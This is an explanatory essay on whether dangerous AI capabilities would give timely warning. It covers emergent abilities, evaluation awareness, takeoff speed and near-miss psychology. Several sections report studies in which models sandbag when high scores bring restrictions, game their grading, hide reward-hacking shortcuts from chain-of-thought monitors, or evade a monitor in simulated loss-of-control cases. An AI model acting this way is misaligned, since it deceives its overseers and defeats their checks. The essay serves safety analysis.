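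A dangerous capability can go unnoticed because nobody has written a test for it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model turned out to have unusually strong control over its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers. Cheng says nobody knew about this ability when Google released the model, because the benchmark for it didn't exist yet, and that the model still beat all other current models at it in October 2026. Being able to control its reasoning when asked doesn't show that a model would hide anything, but the ability is awkward to discover late because reading the chain of thought is one of the main ways to catch a model misbehaving.

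### Abilities that seem to appear overnight

Even with perfect elicitation, testers learn only what the model they test can do. They could extrapolate to the next model if abilities grew smoothly, but for a while researchers thought that many abilities didn't.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it from the smaller models' performance. One of their examples was arithmetic. Small versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, got almost no sums right, but accuracy rose sharply at around 13 billion parameters. This raised the question of whether other abilities, including dangerous ones, could appear in the same way.

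Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from how the tests were scored. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave any credit for a near miss. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the correct one, the improvement was much smoother. They also made ordinary image-recognition networks appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough metric. The dispute was smaller than the titles suggest, because Wei and colleagues had raised the same possibility in their own paper.

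The scoring can produce a jump. For example, suppose an agent has to get every step of a task right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing an n-step task is pⁿ.

| Accuracy per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 50-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 35% | 0.5% |
| 0.93 | 48% | 2.7% |
| 0.96 | 66% | 13% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 60% |

A team that tried the 50-step task 20 times would probably see no successes with the weakest of these agents and about 12 with the strongest. Someone who measured accuracy per step would have seen it rise from 0.90 to 0.99 and might have predicted the increase in successes.

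This mostly supports Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation of the jumps, but it is only partly reassuring. An intruder that gets 45 of 50 steps right has usually set off an alarm, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that measures the danger. The smoother metric offers a chance to forecast the jumps.

The forecasts would be rough. If an agent gets 196 of 200 sample steps right, its measured accuracy is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95% to 99.2%. Its success rate on the 50-step task could therefore be between 8% and 67%. The testers also need to know what the steps are, which is easier for a known kind of cyberattack than for an escape nobody has thought of.

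A real jump is still possible, because steps aren't independent for an agent that checks its work. If an agent with an accuracy of 0.90 per step learned to catch and repair nine in ten of its mistakes, its effective accuracy would be 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.99. This skill alone would raise its success rate on the long task from 0.5% to 60%. The example isn't far-fetched, since Bengio and colleagues listed recovering from errors in long tasks among the weaknesses of 2025 systems.

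Later evidence partly supports both sides. Bengio and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a smooth trend that is easy to extrapolate. They also say that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. An average over many tasks can rise steadily even while particular skills improve suddenly, and those skills are more relevant than the average to whether an AI can take over a data centre.

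### Models that recognise tests

A test can also make a model look safer than it is if the model can tell that it is being tested. The model might behave better than it would in real use, or deliberately do worse at a task, which researchers call sandbagging.

Models can often tell whether they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, asking them which came from tests and which from real use. The score was the chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would earn 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, a little below the human baseline of 0.92. That model is now well out of date, and it would be unsafe to assume that its successors are worse at this.

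Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence runs to the end of 2025, say models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. They describe an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 model answered questions about dangerous subjects after reading that a high score might lead its developers to remove its knowledge of them. One sample of its reasoning included the questions of whether this was a test and whether to underperform in order to be deployed. In several other experiments, models scored lower than usual when given information that high scores would bring restrictions.

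As with the models told to reach a goal "at all costs", the researchers supplied the incentive, so these results show that models can underperform on purpose more than that they do so unprompted. A model that recognises a test may also behave no differently. But test results give a lower bound on a model's abilities, and that bound is much less useful if the model might be choosing how well to perform. More testing of an ordinary program makes a missed ability less likely, whereas a model that recognises the tests could hide the same ability in every run.

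Developers have started to look for evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), on one of its newest models, includes a section on both in its assessment of chemical and biological risks. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that the model didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The lack of sabotage is welcome, but the model could have behaved well because it recognised that it was being tested.

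### Training away the visible sign

A developer that catches a model misbehaving will usually try to train the behaviour out. This may remove the cause, or only the signs the developer can see.

A model may be able to take a shortcut on a task, for example by writing code that passes the checks without solving the problem. If the shortcut earns an extra reward g, and training subtracts a penalty k whenever the model mentions the shortcut in its chain of thought, then an admitted shortcut earns g − k, a silent one earns g, and honest work earns nothing extra. The silent shortcut earns the most however large k is, so a larger penalty only makes the model learn faster to leave the shortcut out of its chain of thought.

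The exception is hard tasks, where a model may need to write out its plan to succeed, so staying silent reduces its reward by some amount c. If c is greater than g, the silent shortcut earns less than honest work, and a large enough penalty pushes the model back to it. The penalty is therefore more likely to work on difficult schemes than on easy ones. As models get better at doing things without thinking aloud, c will fall.

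*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that reading a model's chain of thought could catch far more cheating than watching its actions and outputs alone. Even a weaker model, GPT-4o, could monitor OpenAI's o3-mini this way. When the researchers used the same monitor to penalise bad thoughts too heavily in training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its intentions.

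Google saw something similar by accident when, according to Dragan and Popa, a penalty for taking shortcuts reached a model's written reasoning during a training run. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, according to Google's safety report, as quoted by Cheng. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before. This makes it fairly clear that the penalty caused the model to mention its shortcuts less often.

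As a rough calculation, if the run started with 100 shortcuts, about 11 would be silent and 89 admitted. If 26% more suspicious features means 26% more shortcuts, there would be 126 by the end, with 46 silent and 80 admitted. The cheating would have got worse, with roughly four times as many silent shortcuts, but someone who counted admissions would report a 10% improvement, and someone who counted the tell-tale words would report 61%.

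The model learned to leave out some words because training rewarded it for doing so, which doesn't require a secret plan. Google found the problem because it could compare the model's reasoning with its solutions. Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The case is worrying mainly for behaviour where there is no finished solution to inspect, such as a model's intention to do something next year.

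A simple example gives some support to Christiano's forecast that developers would eliminate crude failures and be left with those in which the AI bides its time. Suppose a model has 90 bad tendencies that show up in testing and 10 that don't, and each round of training removes 80% of the first group and none of the second. After three rounds, the developer has removed about 99% of the tendencies it can detect, but all 10 of the others remain and make up over 90% of what is left.

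The key assumption is that training doesn't change the hidden tendencies. If teaching a model not to lie to testers makes it more honest in general, and each round halves the hidden group too, only about one of those 10 remains. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried to measure how far such lessons carry over. They trained o3 to reason from written rules against covert action, then gave it 26 kinds of test that it hadn't met in training. The rate of covert acts fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models also behaved better when they realised they were being tested, so the researchers couldn't rule out that this explained some of the fall.

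The same doubt applies to more recent good news. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The simplest explanation is that the companies worked on the problem and made progress. The fall in cheating would be strong evidence of this if the testers checked the work itself, but much weaker evidence if they relied on what the models wrote about it.

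### What developers catch early

The record so far contains many more abilities that developers noticed than dangerous ones that surprised them, and developers noticed some early enough to act. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies released new models with extra safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Acting before a test proved the danger was sensible, since tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do.

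Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026, before broadly releasing its Astra model, OpenAI said the model had reached a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. The company planned to limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers at first. A company preparing to sell shares has some reason to advertise a powerful model, but it also has reason not to alarm governments, so the announcement is hard to dismiss as marketing.

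Simple tests may also give advance notice of how a model will behave in more complicated situations. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 29 tasks covering misaligned motives, dangerous capabilities, and the ability to evade monitoring, which included test recognition and sandbagging. They multiplied the three scores, reasoning that a model needs all three to be dangerous. They then put the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure whenever a model achieved a harmful objective undetected by the monitor, GPT-4.1.

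The combined score had a correlation of 0.84 with the models' average failure rates. Capability alone didn't explain the differences in those rates. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, apparently because it was better at evading the monitor. The correlation suggests that developers could identify the riskier models before giving them any real power.

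The correlation of 0.84 is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. With only 13 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. When Huang and colleagues compared scores and failures scenario by scenario, the correlation fell to 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. They also built the scenarios from the same ingredients as the tests. A model that behaved well whenever it recognised a simulation would score as safe on both, and the correlation would be just as high.

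A list of the dangerous abilities testers found doesn't show how many they missed. In principle, two teams could estimate this by testing the same model separately, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If one team found 20 dangerous abilities, the other found 15, and 12 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 20 × 15 / 12 = 25. The teams would have found 23 between them and missed about two. The estimate would be too low if both teams overlooked the same abilities, which is likely when they use the same benchmarks. It would still be better than the present situation, where outsiders mostly have to trust one company's list.

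### Who knows, and when

Outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists. A developer can start using a model inside the company well before releasing it, which is called internal deployment. During that time, the public's picture of what AI can do is out of date, possibly by a lot if the model is also speeding up the company's research. Some people may know about a dangerous ability for months before anyone who might respond to it finds out.

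One case shows both early detection and this delay. On July 28, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using the model Claude Mythos Preview had found better attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, but anyone who read the post could see that AI was getting better at breaking cryptography.

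On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the US government's newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. But they also decided to switch their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

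Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI knew that their models had found weaknesses in encryption before the government or the public did. The companies say they found the weaknesses "in recent months", told the US government "promptly", and consulted it on what to disclose and when. The public learned on December 2. *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) describes two government notices from that day. In one, three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography in current use, and that there was no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and the government then coordinated their statements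 to calm people, after a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets.

Outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was, because the companies are withholding the exact dates, along with their methods and the names of the algorithms. Most of this secrecy has good reasons. Publishing a method would help attackers, and security researchers routinely keep a flaw quiet until people have had time to fix it. The reason for withholding the dates is less obvious. They would help outsiders check how prompt the companies had been, although they might also give rivals a clue about which models to use and how hard the search was.

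The case is mostly good news about detection. The companies test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, and this time the tests worked. But the case was unusually favourable, because a weakness in an algorithm is a mathematical fact that another expert can check, and there was an obvious agency to tell. If a company's tests suggested that its internal model was getting better at deceiving its testers, the finding would be much easier to dispute and the company would be under less pressure to tell anyone.

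Two companies made their discoveries separately, apparently within a fairly short period, which suggests that the ability comes with a certain level of general skill rather than from one laboratory's secret. According to the joint statement, American laboratories aren't the only ones. Another developer with an equally strong model could probably find similar weaknesses and might not report them.

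## How much time would there be between a warning and the point of no return?

A warning is only useful if people can finish responding to it before the point of no return. If a new law takes two years to come into force and the dangerous system is one year away, the law will be too late. The time available depends mostly on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Predictions of how long takeoff will last range from a few minutes to many years.

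### Fast and slow takeoff

Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes, hours or days. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to reach superintelligence within weeks of passing a critical point. He compared this to a nuclear reactor, where each atom that splits can cause others to split. If each split causes 0.9 more on average, one split leads to about ten in total and the reaction dies out. If each causes 1.1 more, the reaction is nearly 14,000 times stronger after 100 rounds. If each improvement to an AI helped it find further improvements in the same way, progress might be slow just below the critical point and explosive just above it, so the earlier trend would give little warning.

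Yudkowsky's comparison between humans and other primates supports the same view. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzees' brains and have much the same layout, but they are far more capable. A modest change in an AI's design might therefore also change its capabilities enormously.

Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even that would be much faster than ordinary growth, since an economy growing at 3% a year takes 23 years to double. His longer essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018) argues that somebody will build very powerful AI before anybody builds incredibly powerful AI, because many developers are competing and a slightly worse version is already worth having. He thought the gap would probably be years, not months. To the argument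 that AI could leap ahead as suddenly as humans outpaced chimpanzees, he replies that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to invent technology until quite late, so that ability had a lot of room to improve quickly, whereas AI developers have been selecting for usefulness all along.

If takeoff is fast, an AI weak enough to fail in public will appear either long before the danger, when its failure seems irrelevant, or a few days before, when there is little time to respond. A slow takeoff leaves years in which moderately capable systems could steal, sabotage and make mistakes. They might not, since the near-copies Hubinger describes could avoid giving a warning during gradual progress too. So far, Christiano seems right about the run-up to human-level AI, because companies have sold one useful generation of models after another. That record is much weaker evidence about what happens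 once AI does most of the research.

Economic growth would be a poor warning even in a slow takeoff. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a scenario in which AI can fully substitute for human workers and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 1 and AI output starts at 1/81, total output grows by about 2% in the first year, 7% in the second, 20% in the third, 50% in the fourth and 100% in the fifth. The economy almost doubles in the four years before the one-year doubling, so this roughly passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. But economic statistics would show nothing very strange for the first two years, and the point of no return might already have passed by the time growth looked unusual.

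There is little historical evidence on this. AI Impacts, a research group, checked estimates of past world output for any growth faster than Christiano's definition allows, and found two apparent cases, one of them between 4000 and 3000 BC. Estimates for that period are little better than guesses, and a doubling that takes 1,000 years leaves plenty of time to respond.

### When AI speeds up AI research

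The main reason to expect progress to accelerate is that AI can help to build better AI, which can then help more. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. It can happen while people still choose what to work on and AI agents write code, run experiments and monitor training runs.

Work that AI can't do will limit the gains. If AI does a share f of the work s times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

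1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI does 80% of the work (f = 0.8) ten times faster (s = 10), research as a whole goes 3.6 times faster. If AI did that 80% instantly, research would go only 5 times faster. If it could instantly do 95% of the work, research would go 20 times faster. The last few tasks that AI can't do therefore matter more than how quickly it does the others.

In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become important bottlenecks. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what its agents produced. Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Asking whether AI could automate Epoch, Mantell and Stewart (2026) conclude "not yet" in *The Epoch Brief*.

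Computing power is another limit. A company with a thousand good ideas and enough chips to test only ten has to wait, however quickly its agents write the code. OpenAI expects this limit to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear. Changes in computing power also make the speed-up harder to measure. OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments each in August 2026, but the company also had far more computing power than before.

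Restricting a single model after a warning may make that model safer without slowing the company's research much, because the company can use its scarce computing power on other models. In August, OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59% in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, but work on other models grew enough to offset about 85% of the drop.

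Experiments also take time, however clever the experimenter. Luuk models an agent that tests hypotheses one at a time. A more intelligent agent picks better hypotheses but can't run a test any faster. Let r be the share of hypotheses that would lead to progress, and β the chance that the agent goes straight to the best one instead of picking at random. Each test then succeeds with probability

β + (1 − β)r.

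If 10% of hypotheses are good (r = 0.1), a smarter agent with β = 0.9 succeeds in 91% of its tests and a less smart one with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19%, so the smarter agent progresses 4.8 times as fast. Its advantage grows as good hypotheses become rarer, but it can't exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9 times. In Luuk's simulations, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow and 9.4 when they were quick. Making agents wait for permission at certain steps cut the smarter agent's advantage in a digital setting from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

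These limits follow from the assumption that intelligence can't shorten a test. That is reasonable for growing cells in a dish, but doubtful for AI research, where a good researcher can often learn the same thing from a smaller training run. Luuk accepts that the limits are weaker in purely digital work. The model is a better argument against an AI inventing new weapons in a weekend than against AI research going several times faster.

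### Counting the months

Suppose that capability doubles every d months and that the dangerous level is R times the level that produces the warning. The interval between the warning and the danger is

d × log₂(R).

With d = 4 and R = 16, the interval is four doublings, or 16 months. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last because AI is speeding up research, the interval is 4 + 3.2 + 2.56 + 2.05, or about 12 months. These inputs are illustrative, and nobody knows the real value of R.

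| Doubling time | R = 4 | R = 16 | R = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14 months | 28 months | 42 months |
| 4 months | 8 months | 16 months | 24 months |
| 4 months, then 20% less each time | 7 months | 12 months | 15 months |

Suppose, again for illustration, that a binding rule takes effect 24 months after a warning. The rule would come 8 months too late if doubling times stay at four months, and 12 months too late if they shrink. Actual delays vary widely. Illinois's AI law, signed in July 2026, requires independent audits only from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, whereas governments adopted two treaties within five months of the Chernobyl disaster. A company can stop a training run much faster, so 12 months might be ample time to halt training but far too little to bring a binding rule into force.

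An error in R matters less than it might seem, because doubling R adds only one doubling time to the interval. If R were 64 instead of 16, people would have eight more months at a steady d = 4. An error in d changes the length of every doubling. With R = 16 and seven-month doublings, the 24-month rule would arrive four months before the point of no return.

Shrinking doubling times are worse than they look in the table. If the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 20% less time than the last, all future doublings together take 4/(1 − 0.8), or 20 months. A 24-month rule would then be too late no matter how high the dangerous level is. Real growth would presumably reach a limit before that, but the limit might be well above the dangerous level. An earlier warning adds more time in this case, because earlier doublings took longer. If the dangerous level is four doublings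 away, a warning two doublings earlier would add 5 + 6.25 months, bringing the total from about 12 months to about 23.

The interval starts when AI reaches the warning level, not when the public hears about it. If a company's internal model is already one doubling ahead of the released model that causes an incident, people have 12 months left instead of 16. They may then spend several of those months arguing about whether the incident was a warning. Other developers may also catch up. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models with downloadable weights score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. If a closed model showed a dangerous hacking ability, people might have only about that long before anyone could download a similar model.

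The other way to respond in time is to slow AI down. If developers doubled d from four months to eight as soon as the warning came, the time before the point of no return would grow from 16 months to 32. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

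### How fast AI is improving now

The best-known measure of d comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR gives models a set of tasks and scores each task by how long it takes a skilled person, using either measured or estimated times. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes about half the time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) gave the doubling time of this horizon as about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days (about 4.4 months) in 2025. The fall from 2024 to 2025 is very roughly 15% per doubling, which makes the case in which d shrinks worth taking seriously, though two figures are weak evidence of a trend.

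These measurements became less precise in 2026 as models became too capable for the tasks. In January, METR (2026) expanded its collection to 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person at least eight hours, but it had timed people on only five of those 31. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that METR estimated about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, which at four months per doubling is more than 14 months of progress, nearly as long as the 16-month interval in the example. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March thought that forecast much too conservative.

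METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covered public models. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If they are similarly weak at choosing research directions, people could remain a bottleneck in AI research for a while after agents take over most of the coding.

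OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) used data from real work inside the company to estimate how often agents completed research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on these longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so by this rough comparison, the length of task they could do at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months.

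The task lengths are estimates, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The figures understate progress if researchers handed over harder work as the agents improved, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks the agents did badly. For the September report, OpenAI had an AI classifier judge whether each task had succeeded, and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in that report, a human had to intervene at least once.

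Success also varied by type of work. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI described humans as "still central to AI development" (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). By the speed-up formula, tasks with a 25% success rate could hold back the whole process even if agents did everything else well.

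Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that people who extrapolate from METR's benchmark greatly overestimate AI. He calculates that the benchmark trend implies an 80% success rate on 26.7-hour tasks for September 1. That is 133 times his central estimate from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate from Google's (about 9 minutes). As Naam discusses, the 80% standard is harsh on messy work, because no agent can meet it if a quarter of the tasks are impossible. But it is hard to explain such a large gap by impossible tasks alone.

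However, a constant gap between AI's performance on benchmarks and at real work doesn't by itself change the warning interval. If AI is always 100 times worse at real work, it will reach both the warning level and the dangerous level later by the same number of doublings, so the time between them will be the same. Naam's more relevant claim is that OpenAI's 80% horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continued, both d and the interval would be longer, but four months of data from one company is weak evidence that it will.

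The companies' own accounts of whether AI is speeding up AI research differ widely. In October, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" at its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, though AI was automating some parts of the work. Google based this on evidence that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In an interview published on November 29, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

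Both statements could be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory needs more and more help just to keep a steady pace, and AI could be providing that help. An interview is also less rigorous evidence than a safety report, and a company has commercial reasons to sound as if it is pulling ahead. Google's measurement deserves more weight, but it doesn't show that AI contributes little.

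Progress at Anthropic appears to be faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's conclusions from several months of studying the company with deep access to its data. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. It saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. If task length doubled every 5.3 months in the earlier period, midway between Greenblatt's figures for 2024 and 2025, and its growth has since sped up as much as METR's measure did, 16-fold growth would now take about 10.5 months, with a range of 7 to 16 months.

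Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. The unreleased models make the acceleration visible. It seems more likely than not that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but it is much less certain that the speedup is a factor of two, and Google's result is a reason not to assume the same of every company.

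### Do slow institutions buy time?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI has its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, which fits METR's results on judgement.

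They are probably right about most of the economy. A hospital can't replace its procedures every four months because a better model has come out. Slow adoption gives people some protection against losing control, because an AI that escaped while humans still ran the power stations would have fewer resources to use. Taking over the world is also an extremely open-ended task, so weak judgement might hold an AI back even after it became excellent at hacking.

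But an AI could escape before the whole economy adopts it. It needs enough access in only one place, most likely an AI company, because adoption is fastest there. At OpenAI's research organisation, agents' total running time was less than people's working time before June 2026. By mid-August, the organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from agents for every day of human work.

If organisations need years to change how they work, that includes regulators that have to hire people who can inspect frontier models, as well as hospitals that buy the models. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call for institutional reform and more investment in society's resilience, and that work makes most sense before a warning. Slow adoption could also reduce the number of public warnings, because an AI has few chances to fail publicly if hardly anyone outside the company that built it uses it for important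 work.

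## Why might early incidents be seen and still not acted on?

Even if a warning comes years before the danger, people may see it and do nothing useful. They may take a near miss as proof that a system is safe, get used to small failures, or have something to lose by admitting that an event was serious. They may also respond strongly in a way that makes things worse. Most of the evidence comes from storms, spacecraft, reactors and epidemics, because AI has a short history of incidents.

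### Near misses that feel like successes

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but didn't, mostly by luck. Suppose a system is equally likely to be sound or faulty. A dangerous malfunction happens in 1% of a sound system's runs and 20% of a faulty one's, and half of all malfunctions end in disaster. The chance of a near miss is then 0.5% per run for a sound system and 10% for a faulty one. After one near miss, the probability that the system is faulty rises from 50% to

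0.10 / (0.10 + 0.005) ≈ 95%,

which is exactly as high as a disaster would have raised it. But someone who records only that there was no disaster will draw the opposite conclusion. A sound system avoids disaster 99.5% of the time and a faulty one 90% of the time, so for this observer the probability of a fault falls to about 47%.

Experiments suggest that many people judge a near miss much as they judge a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and both sets of ratings differed significantly from those after a failure.

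In a second set of studies, participants chose between a safer and a riskier option. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same data on failures but gave only one group a paragraph about earlier near misses. That paragraph led people to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, though they hadn't necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. If that is right, giving staff better statistics won't do much to reduce complacency.

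Experts also seem to be reassured by near misses. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* covers a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin that included specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. Like members of the public, the specialists bought less flood insurance after a near miss, and some bought none. Both groups were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

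The effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a later paper in which the same three researchers found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but take more care when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind of near miss "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". Visible harm makes people more likely to see a near miss as vulnerable. In a hurricane experiment, Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who had read about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who had read about one with obvious damage or about none at all. The harmless version made people more optimistic in general, but it didn't change their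 willingness to take risks.

These choices were mostly about imaginary hazards, and people may behave differently when their own lives are at risk. Dillon cites a field study of two real hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave, so a false alarm doesn't always make people complacent. But an AI agent that partly escapes a secure environment leaves no visible damage, so most AI near misses will probably reassure people.

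### Getting used to failure

Repeated near misses can change the standard people use to judge the next one. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. After several earlier flights, engineers had found that hot gas had damaged the rubber O-rings sealing the joints of the booster rockets, which wasn't supposed to happen. The shuttle had come home safely each time, so they analysed the damage and accepted it as a tolerable risk. On the eve of the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that cold weather could stop the rings from sealing. NASA officials questioned their evidence, and the manufacturer's managers overruled the engineers. In Vaughan's account, people mostly followed the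 rules while their idea of what was normal slowly shifted.

The engineers learned something from the safe flights, but less than it seemed. If ten malfunctions in a row end harmlessly, the chance that the next one ends in disaster could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only if the next malfunction happens under similar conditions, and the weather for Challenger's last launch was much colder than for any earlier launch. AI developers change the conditions with every new model, so ten harmless incidents with weak models are weak evidence of how an eleventh incident, with a strong model, would end.

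Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that most complex accidents follow warnings that people had reasons to ignore. Several faults have to coincide, and each has usually occurred before without serious consequences. Some people even treat the near misses of the Cold War as evidence that nuclear war was never likely, since no country has destroyed a city with a nuclear weapon since 1945. This view of accidents partly reflects hindsight, because investigators search the records of failed missions much harder than those of successful ones. A long list of ignored warnings therefore doesn't prove that anyone could have picked them out at the time.

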